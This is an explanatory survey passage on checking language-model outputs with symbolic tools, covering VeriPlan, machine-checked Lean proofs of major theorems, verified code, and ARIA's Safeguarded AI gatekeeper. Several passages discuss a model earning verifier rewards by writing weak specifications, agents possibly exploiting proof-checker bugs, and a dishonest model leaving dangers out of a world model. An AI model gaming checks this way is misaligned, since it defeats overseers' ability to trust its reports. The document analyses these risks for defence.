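Another system in practical use, described in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026), helps write damage reports on medical devices. It checks dates and serial numbers by exact comparison with the source, and free text by similarity of meaning. It caught over 83% of invented details such as dates and serial numbers, and 72% of those in free text. An exact comparison is useful only if the software first finds the right items to compare.

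### A planner joined to a model checker

Amazon's customers can skip reviewing the rules. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) makes user review central to a system that checks plans for everyday tasks.

In one of their scenarios, a counsellor has to take three members of a family from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. The second person cannot be left alone with the first or the third. VeriPlan handles the task in five steps:

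1. GPT-4 writes a plan.
2. GPT-4 also extracts the rules from the user's request and converts them into temporal logic, using templates for common types such as "A must happen before B".
3. The system translates the rules back into English, and the user confirms or corrects each one. The user also sets how strictly each rule applies.
4. GPT-4 converts the plan into the input language of PRISM, a model checker. A model checker is a program that examines every state a system can reach and reports any that break a rule.
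5. If the plan breaks a rule, GPT-4 receives the list of violations and tries again, up to three times in all.

A valid plan takes the second person across, then the first, then brings the second back before fetching the third. One participant in the user study had not thought of bringing anyone back until the system suggested it.

The user confirms an English sentence, but the model checker uses a formula, and the two can differ. Lee and colleagues' own list of example formulas seems to contain such a mismatch. The English rule says that a robot keeps cleaning until it has finished or its battery runs out. The formula is

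G(cleaning U (complete ∨ ¬battery dead)),

where U means "until". The "not" sign (¬) is in the wrong place. As written, the robot only has to clean until the battery is *not* dead, which is already true at the start, so a robot that stands still with a full battery satisfies the rule. A user who reads only the English would not notice.

The system also translates the plan, so the model checker may approve a version that differs from the one the user sees. If the user relaxes a rule, the system may not check it, or may accept a plan that breaks it and give a warning.

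Twelve people tried VeriPlan with and without its main features. They rated the full system's plans as better than those of GPT-4 alone, and found the system more useful and more satisfying. When the researchers removed the step for correcting rules, five people gave up within two attempts because they could see that the rules were wrong. The study measured people's opinions, not whether the plans were correct.

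### The dispute over the name

In 2025, Marcus published the essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, named after models from OpenAI and xAI that improved when they could write and run code. He accused leading machine-learning researchers of trying for decades to suppress neurosymbolic AI, and wrote that it was now "quietly winning". Chiatti and colleagues also count tool use as neurosymbolic, because the model passes part of the task to components with exactly defined semantics.

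Critics saw Marcus's essay as a retreat. In the Hacker News discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an anonymous commenter summed up his argument as saying that models do better with Python, Python is symbolic, and so he was right all along. The commenter called this "a surrender". On this view, the interpreter is ordinary software that contains nothing specific to the question, and the achievement is that a large model learned what code to write. That fits Sutton's preference for general methods over built-in human knowledge. In his defence, Marcus had already written in 2018 that researchers should keep deep learning as one tool among several.

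The measurements support part of each position. Li and colleagues found that exact execution accounted for most of the improvement on multi-step questions, so the symbolic part contributes to accuracy. In Singh and colleagues' tests, models using the same method scored between 19% and 97% on school maths, so most of the difference between good and bad systems comes from the neural network.

The name "neurosymbolic" matters for safety only if these systems keep the original reasons for trust. If Marcus and Chiatti and colleagues are right, tool use partly restores three of those reasons. It helps a system generalise, because code that multiplies two numbers works for numbers of any length, just as DeepProbLog's rule for addition did. A solver can prove that an answer follows from the formulas it was given, though those formulas may be wrong. People can also read the code or formulas behind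 a particular answer, but not the network that wrote them.

People can read a formal rule and still misunderstand it. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied the policies that control who can access data in cloud systems. On the hardest task in their user study, people reviewing a policy change were right only 39% of the time without the team's tool and 93% of the time with it. The tool calculates exactly which requests a policy allows and has a language model simplify the description. It then measures how closely the simplified version matches the exact one, and shows the exact one if the match is too poor. The exact method can check the model's translation because the policy is already formal.

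Tool use alone does not ensure that a system enforces rules during use, which was the fourth argument for neurosymbolic methods. A model with a Python interpreter may answer without calling it or without using its result. Enforcement requires software outside the model that acts on the result of a check, for example by withholding any answer that Amazon's service has not approved, or by blocking an agent's action as a shield does.

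If the critics are right, calling programs restores much less of the trustworthiness that neurosymbolic systems promised. The interpreter makes calculations reliable, so the model gets more answers right, but trust in the whole system still rests on its test results. Most code that a model writes to answer a question has no specification, so there is nothing to prove it correct against. Developers added the interpreter to improve performance, and although people can read the code, nothing requires them to.

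## Machine-checked proofs and verified code from language models

A theorem's statement specifies exactly what a proof must establish. Programmers can write specifications for their code too. In both fields, language models now write the proofs as well as the results.

### How a proof checker works

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers do the checking because it takes so many steps. In Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, every statement is a type, much as "whole number" and "piece of text" are types in ordinary programming languages. A proof of the statement, called a proof term, is an object of that type. Lean checks a proof roughly as other languages check that a program never multiplies a number by a piece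 of text.

Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. It takes any two claims p and q and a proof h that both are true, and concludes "q and p". The second line is the proof term. `h.right` is the part of h that proves q, `h.left` is the part that proves p, and the angle brackets join them in the new order. Lean would reject `⟨h.left, h.right⟩` because it has a proof of p where the statement needs a proof of q.

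The proof terms of serious theorems are too long to write by hand. People and language models mostly write tactics, short commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction on n", and Lean turns them into a proof term. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then checks the term. It rejects an invalid term whether the error came from a bug in a tactic or from a language model. As long as the kernel is sound, readers can accept a proof without trusting its author or following the argument.

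A new proof can cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

Until recently, people had to write formal proofs themselves. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Hales uses the term autoformalisation for the alternative, in which an AI system reads a proof written for people and writes the formal version.

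### AlphaProof and the checker's reward

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a proof checker to train a neural network (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). It follows the design of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The rules of those games determine who has won, so the system can learn from millions of games without a human judge. Competition problems in mathematics, however, are written in ordinary language, and a person normally has to mark the answers.

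DeepMind's team got around this as follows:

1. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, or roughly 80 for each problem.
2. AlphaProof's network looked at what remained to be proved and suggested tactics. A tree search, which explores many possible sequences of steps, followed the most promising ones.
3. Lean ran each tactic and returned whatever was still unproved.
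4. When nothing remained, the proof was complete and the network received a reward. Training then made it more likely to suggest the tactics that had worked.

A reward from a proof checker is much harder to exploit than a score learned from human preferences, because the checker rejects invalid arguments even when they look convincing.

Translation errors did little harm during training. For example, a problem about positive whole numbers might be translated using Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Trying to prove or disprove the altered statement is still useful practice. In a competition, the same error could mean solving the wrong problem, so people translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand.

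AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that their combined score reached silver-medal level, the first time an AI system had reached medal standard. AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

### Three large proofs in 2026

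General-purpose language models have since taken over much of this work. In September 2025, when the company Math Inc. formalised the prime number theorem, people still had to give the AI further guidance whenever it got stuck. In March 2026, Math Inc. announced a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions. It came to about 500,000 lines, which later editing cut to 200,000. Three much larger proofs followed in the autumn:

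| Theorem | Lines of Lean | Source of the formal statement | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | Mathlib | formal version of a known proof |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library | formal version of a known proof, with repairs |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | Mathlib | first proof of any kind |

By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days on a formal proof of the theorem, writing about six billion tokens and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude was a general-purpose model, unlike the neural part of AlphaProof, which was specialised for proof, but an ordinary symbolic program still checked the work.

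Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to examine the result. Buzzard had funding for a five-year project to formalise a more modern proof of the same theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to a 96-core machine. In a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reported that the proof compiled and that its final statement was the right one. He had already been 99.9% sure the theorem was true, so he thought the work revealed "essentially nothing" new about the mathematics. He was more interested in what it implied for newer research, where papers sometimes rely on results that experts believe but nobody has written down.

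The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. The company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to formalise the proof. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as errors in tables, but *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, who carried out the project, found an issue in a published argument and took a different route.

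### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed the most careful checking, because it was new and no person had read it all. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeta function ζ, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

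They followed four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

**Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** In Mathlib's version, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) also described this work more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof.

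**Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.

A library this large could contain a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" that states something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the library proved exactly that statement.

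Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed record of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. This rules out a proof that simply adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files. Nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

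Rubinstein (2026), a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks on his university's servers and recorded them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He also checked a version shortened to 76,000 lines. Both he and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, so the family of models that helped find the proof also helped check it. But the results came from ordinary programs, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the runs.

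Because the proof had been checked, mathematicians could be sure the theorem was true before anyone had finished a readable explanation of why. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft for human readers, with help from several AI systems. The draft reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements but did not prove any of them outright.

### Statements that go wrong

A kernel checks the proof but not whether the statement is the intended one. Buzzard gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

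People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Suppose someone repairs the theorem by requiring a, b and c to be positive, but accidentally also requires their product to be zero. No numbers meet both conditions, so the theorem is trivially true. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, but that proof would establish nothing about Fermat's equation.

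The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and built from definitions that experts have already checked. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of most of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. When Buzzard wrote about it in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of these sporadic groups carefully.

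He thought the best evidence for the definitions was that Axiom's code had proved the theorem. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a group. If the definition of a sporadic group described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no valid proof could exist. The proof is weaker evidence against definitions that are too broad. If one of the families on the list accidentally included every finite group, the classification would be trivially true.

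Sometimes the code accompanying a paper omits the main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimated that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily believe that Lean had checked the main result.

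### Errors in the checker

The guarantee also depends on the kernel. Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and discoveries briefly spiked in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Such a bug might let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Some people worried that an AI agent told to prove a hard theorem might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unasked.

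One defence is to use several checkers written by different programmers, since these are unlikely to share a bug. A public comparison site now lists 36 for Lean. But checkers that implement the same logic would share any flaw in that logic.

Breitner therefore wanted a checker that came with a proof of its own. In July 2026 he had Claude start on a prototype that would justify each of its steps using a simpler logical system based on set theory. Such a checker does not have to be reliable in general, because each proof it accepts comes with its own justification. After a few weeks the prototype could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but justifying every step made it too slow for practical use.

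He then created a checker called con-leche and proved that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is consistent. Because of this result, the checker does not have to justify each step again while it runs. It took three minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An older version gave no verdict on that proof because it did not support one of the definitions. That is inconvenient but does not weaken the guarantee, which covers only the proofs that con-leche accepts.

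### Programs that come with proofs

con-leche is itself an example of verified software, a program with a proof that it meets its specification for every permitted input. Programmers usually write such a specification in two parts. The precondition states what the program may assume about its input, and the postcondition states what must be true of its output.

In the programming language Dafny, programmers write these conditions as part of the code. Dafny's verifier translates the program and its conditions into logical formulas and sends them to a solver. Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a language widely used for fast, reliable software. In Lean, an author can write the program, the specification and the proof in one language, and the kernel checks the proof. Users of Dafny and Verus have to trust the solver and the software that translates code into formulas, which together are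 much larger than Lean's kernel, but the solver finds many of the proofs automatically.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* places automatic solvers and systems like Lean at opposite ends of a spectrum. Amazon runs automatic solvers about a billion times a day to check who can access customers' stored data, but these solvers handle only a simple logical language. Systems like Lean can express almost any mathematics but are notoriously hard to use. Language models make them easier to use by doing much of the difficult writing they require.

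Loops are one of the main difficulties for automatic tools. The following program adds the numbers from 1 to n:

```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    total = total + i
```

The precondition is that n is a whole number and at least 0, and the postcondition is that total = n(n + 1)/2. A verifier cannot run the loop for every possible n. Instead it needs a loop invariant, a condition that stays true however many times the loop has run. Here the invariant "total = i(i + 1)/2, and i is at most n" works, and the proof has three parts:

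- It is true at the start, when i and total are both 0.
- Each pass preserves it. The pass adds i + 1 to the total, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. The loop runs only while i is less than n, so i + 1 is still at most n.
- It gives the required result at the end. The loop stops when i is no longer less than n, so i = n and the total is n(n + 1)/2.

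A barrier function uses the same pattern of argument, reasoning about a single step to show that a physical system stays safe. A solver can often check an invariant routinely, but finding one can require insight, and no algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program.

Success rates depend heavily on the verification language. In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, each requiring a language model to write a program and a proof. Models at the time solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but Dafny's solver automatically finds many proof steps that a model has to write itself in Lean. The Lean figure is probably far too low for current models, since Claude wrote more than 13 million lines of Lean proof for Fermat's Last Theorem a year later.

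### Local models and classical verifiers

Small models can also be useful if an established verifier checks their suggestions. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines ESBMC, an existing verifier for C programs, with language models that run on a single local machine. It was built for companies that cannot send their source code to an outside provider.

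The system, VeriBMC, uses the language model only when cheaper methods fail:

1. ESBMC tries to prove the program correct, or find an error, without help.
2. If it cannot decide, a conventional program generates simple candidate invariants by comparing pairs of variables and constants, such as "i is at most n". ESBMC keeps those it can prove.
3. If these are not enough, the language model proposes invariants. ESBMC tests each proposal, and the system splits it into parts, keeps the parts that hold and combines them with others. The model sees the results and tries again.

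Pirzada and colleagues tested five models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters on 499 problems. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 431, or 86.4%. The system solved 75 problems without calling a language model. The symbolic steps helped the weakest model most. That model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, solved 342 problems with them and 307 when it had to propose complete invariants by itself.

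A wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, unless ESBMC has a bug. Each problem specifies the property to prove, so the model cannot replace it with an easier one. When the system runs out of attempts, it reports "unknown".

These problems are mostly about short programs and single loops. Larger systems usually combine verified and unverified parts. For example, Lean's website describes how Amazon checks Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of the model. They also run the model and the production code on the same inputs and look for differences. The proofs cover the model, but the evidence that the production code matches it comes from testing.

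### Correct programs that do nothing useful

A proof can also hold for a useless program if its specification is too weak. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. In Dafny, this program satisfies the specification:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
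{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which requires that no element of the output b be larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no elements to be out of order, so Dafny would report that the program is correct.

The obvious repairs leave gaps of their own. The table adds one requirement at a time and shows a wrong output that still passes when the input is 3, 1, 3:

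| Requirements so far | Wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | the empty list |
| It also has the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains the same values as the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| It also contains each value the same number of times | none |

Only the last version is complete, and a programmer can express it in Dafny with one more line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. A multiset is a collection that ignores order but counts repetitions. Even then, the specification doesn't limit running time, so an extremely slow sorting method would pass.

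Sorting is one of the best understood tasks in computing, but language models often get the specification wrong for less familiar tasks. In Verus-SpecGym, even the best model did so on more than a fifth of the problems. A programmer is likely to notice a specification that is too strict, because correct programs fail verification, but one that is too loose causes no visible failure because the proof succeeds.

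The risk grows when the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof. If training rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts its work, it can easily earn the reward by writing a weak specification. AlphaProof could not do this because it was given the statements it had to prove. Developers can impose the same separation on software by having people, or at least a different model, set the specification first.

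They can also test a specification before anyone writes the program. A specification for sorting is too loose if it accepts 1, 1, 3 as the result of sorting 3, 1, 3, and too strict if it rejects 1, 3, 3. Such tests can find errors but, like other tests, cannot show that none remain.

### Trust in the output without trust in the model

Researchers who verify neural networks try to prove something about the network's weights. With machine-checked proofs and programs, the guarantee covers only the output, so the network can be arbitrarily large and opaque. Chiatti and colleagues point out that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular intermediate result, but this does not affect the validity of the finished proof. Even a dishonest model's proof can be trusted if the kernel accepts it and the formal statement correctly expresses the intended claim.

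This is why scaling helped this safety argument, though it made several others harder to use. A larger network is harder to verify or read, but it can prove more, and its proofs are no harder to trust. A language model whose proofs are checked resembles Breitner's first prototype, which had to justify each result as it went along. Breitner proved that his program con-leche never gives a wrong answer, but nobody has done this for a language model.

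Machine checking also changes what people have to read. In 2018, supporters of programmatic policies wanted engineers to read the whole policy. Nobody will read 17 million lines of Lean, but many mathematicians can read the single statement that those lines prove. A software specification may be much shorter than the program and so take less work to check, but it may be nearly as long if, for example, the program has to follow hundreds of separate tax rules.

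An untrustworthy model can still do harm in several ways after its output has been checked. A payment program that has been proved to charge the right amount might also write card numbers to a public log, if the specification doesn't forbid it. The files that contain a proof can be dangerous too, because compiling Lean code can run other code on the same computer. Buzzard put Anthropic's files in a sandbox, an isolated part of his machine, before he tried to compile them, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. For the Riemann hypothesis, the independent checkers worked from an exported file that contained the proof but no code that could run.

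A proof checker also does not show why a model failed to produce a proof. The theorem may be false, the problem may be too hard, or the model may not have tried. If developers rely on a model to look for security flaws in a program, a proof that one type of flaw is absent is valuable whatever the model's motives. But if the model reports that it found neither a proof nor a flaw, developers can trust that report only as much as they trust the model.

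Finally, the proof usually covers only one component of a larger system. Marra and colleagues call it an open challenge to establish when guarantees about components extend to the whole system. Like a shield, a verified braking program still depends on the component that measures the distance to the obstacle.

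## The Safeguarded AI programme and its change of course

Engineers can prove that a braking program is correct, but not that the car it controls is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending proof to the effects an AI system has on the world, an approach it named "guaranteed safe AI". Seventeen researchers wrote the paper, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers; Seshia, who had described the obstacles to verified AI in 2016; and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, built a £59 million programme around the same idea and made David Dalrymple the programme's first director.

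### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

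The world model is the main addition to earlier work on verifying networks. The ACAS Xu proofs covered only the advice the networks gave, but whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they move, what the pilots do and the wind. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about outcomes such as collisions, so the model has to include everything that could affect those outcomes.

Nobody can predict pilots or wind exactly, so the model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Where there are enough data, it gives probabilities, such as a 2% chance of a strong gust. Elsewhere it only lists what might happen, and the proof must hold for every possibility. A model of a pedestrian might allow any movement of up to three metres per second. This is much simpler than predicting what a person will do, but it forces a car to be very cautious.

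Engineers already write such models by hand for some aircraft controllers. For more complex systems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the writing, for example by using language models to turn scientific knowledge into programs that include probabilities. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A neural network world simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still.

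Verma and colleagues wanted engineers to read the policy itself. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the policy to be opaque and ask people to read the world model and the specification instead. They think this may be easier, since the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, but they leave the question to experiment. Chess is a favourable example because people invented its rules and know them exactly, whereas they have to discover how a hospital or a power grid behaves.

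### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, proposed using these parts to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI act only within limits that people have agreed. For an AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. Experts and other affected people write the world model and the specification with the help of language models. People review every change, as programmers do with shared code.
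2. A training process turns a powerful AI model into a controller for the grid, in a form that is easier to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A small, verified proof checker accepts or rejects the proof.
5. If the checker accepts it, the controller can start work. Software then compares events on the grid with the world model, and a simpler backup controller can take over if the two disagree.

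A dishonest model could do little damage in the third step, because the checker would reject a false proof, but it could do much more in the first step by leaving a danger out of the world model. Dalrymple therefore limited the models used in that first step to roughly human ability, but allowed a much more capable model to produce the controller.

The gatekeeper mainly checks the whole controller in advance, whereas a shield checks each action as the agent proposes it. Dalrymple also considered adding shields and other checks during use.

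### A limit on harm

One of Dalrymple's example specifications sets a limit on the harm an AI may cause compared with doing nothing. In words, it requires that

P(someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

To check this, one runs the world model twice under the same conditions, once with the AI in control and once with the AI inactive. Suppose a storm damages the grid and a hospital patient depends on mains power:

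| What happens | Patient if the AI does nothing | Patient if the AI is in control | Counts against the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storm cuts off the hospital whatever the AI does | harmed | harmed | no |
| The AI reroutes power to the hospital in time | harmed | unharmed | no |
| The AI reroutes power and overloads the hospital's line | unharmed | harmed | yes |

The specification limits the total probability of cases like the last one, and rescues do not offset them. A controller would fail if it saved people in 10% of scenarios but, in 0.1%, harmed someone who would otherwise have been unharmed.

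An AI that never acts would satisfy this specification perfectly, so the gatekeeper also needs a performance requirement, which Dalrymple's procedure includes. The comparison with doing nothing can also be too lenient. If an AI already runs the whole grid, switching it off might cause a national blackout that harms thousands of people, and harm to any of them would then no longer count against the AI.

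Someone also has to define "harmed". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the word is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They warn that a measurable substitute for harm may work well in ordinary situations but fail once a powerful AI system optimises for it.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics have focused on the world model. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to a machine only if the symbols describe the machine and its surroundings accurately. NASA's engineers used formal verification to rule out some design errors in the onboard computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. Self-driving cars also lack a proof that they will not crash, although companies have spent heavily on them and such a proof would be very valuable.

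The objection is strongest in biology. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA and proves that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. To do this for an unfamiliar virus, the AI would have to predict the virus's effects on the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

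Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements to start from. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They propose estimating those facts from data and making cautious assumptions about the rest.

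In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, objects that the framework has only moved the safety problem "around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. The speaker would prefer researchers to list the dangers that concern them and examine each one directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex. Part of their answer is to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again, which keeps n small. But the calculation needs a reliable value for ε, which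 is hard to obtain for situations that nobody has seen.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker, because a hostile AI needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's knowledge of the world might also be stored in a neural network that nobody can read. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate.

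Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and the public can then challenge those assumptions. This is a good reason to write such models even for systems that nobody can prove safe, but it does not show that effort is better spent on a proof based on a doubtful model than on testing.

Supporters can also choose easier tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues list several that need no complicated model, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Software can check exactly whether an order matches a list of known pathogens, but it cannot determine with the same exactness whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous. Narrow guarantees like these avoid most of the objections, but they cover only dangers that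 people have already identified.

### ARIA's original plan

ARIA wanted guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple divided the programme into three areas, each meant to answer a common reason for dismissing the idea:

| Area | Work | Objection it was meant to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | a language for world models, specifications and proofs, with a proof checker | nobody can specify safety in the real world |
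| Machine learning | AI models that write world models, find proofs and train controllers | systems with proofs would be uncompetitive |
| Applications | trials in areas such as electricity grids, telecommunications and medicine | nobody would use such systems |

He agreed with Sutton that people should not build their own picture of the world into an AI system. The scaffolding would therefore provide a general mathematical language rather than a fixed list of the kinds of things that exist. AI models would write most of the descriptions in this language, supervised by experts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects that the agency funded on the theory. Many of them use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together.

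The plan was also political. Dalrymple hoped to show that governments and companies could agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with proven limits. He used a simplified game-theoretic model to examine when no party would gain by leaving such an agreement on its own. He concluded that, for the agreement to last, the process would have to make unrestricted AI safe to use within 15 years, and restricted systems would have to deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI until then.

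ARIA later added ideas for international cooperation, including joint workshops and shared funding. Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2024 framework, argued in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell medicines without them.

### The cancelled £18 million grant

In June 2025, ARIA invited proposals for the programme's machine-learning area (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025). ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single UK non-profit, which would keep powerful AI models in a secure facility and use them to produce narrower systems with proofs of safety. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit, and applicants had to find at least £3.6 million from other sources.

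Applicants had up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for questions about matters such as governance, security and funding. ARIA emphasised these matters because Dalrymple thought the work could make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents. A method for making AI meet any specification also works for harmful ones.

Applications closed on 1 October. By 28 November, ARIA had cancelled the grant without choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought AI companies would soon supply many of the capabilities the programme needed. He had also come to think ARIA would probably reject every applicant. When he mentioned this, the agency's chief technology officer suggested cancelling the grant immediately.

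The forecast was right about proof search. Within a year, Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Lean community had certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find. But the grant would also have funded work on controllers that a verifier could prove safe, and on models of real systems such as power grids. Success in pure mathematics is little evidence that general-purpose models can do either kind of work, because mathematicians start with exact definitions. Network verifiers also still work only on networks far smaller than the leading AI models.

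In 2026, ARIA also dropped the planned second round of applications in energy, medicine and other physical systems. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA had thought developers might not make dangerous dual-use AI (AI with both civilian and harmful uses) openly available. By 2026 it considered that hypothesis false, and a gatekeeper is harder to promote when customers can already use the powerful model directly.

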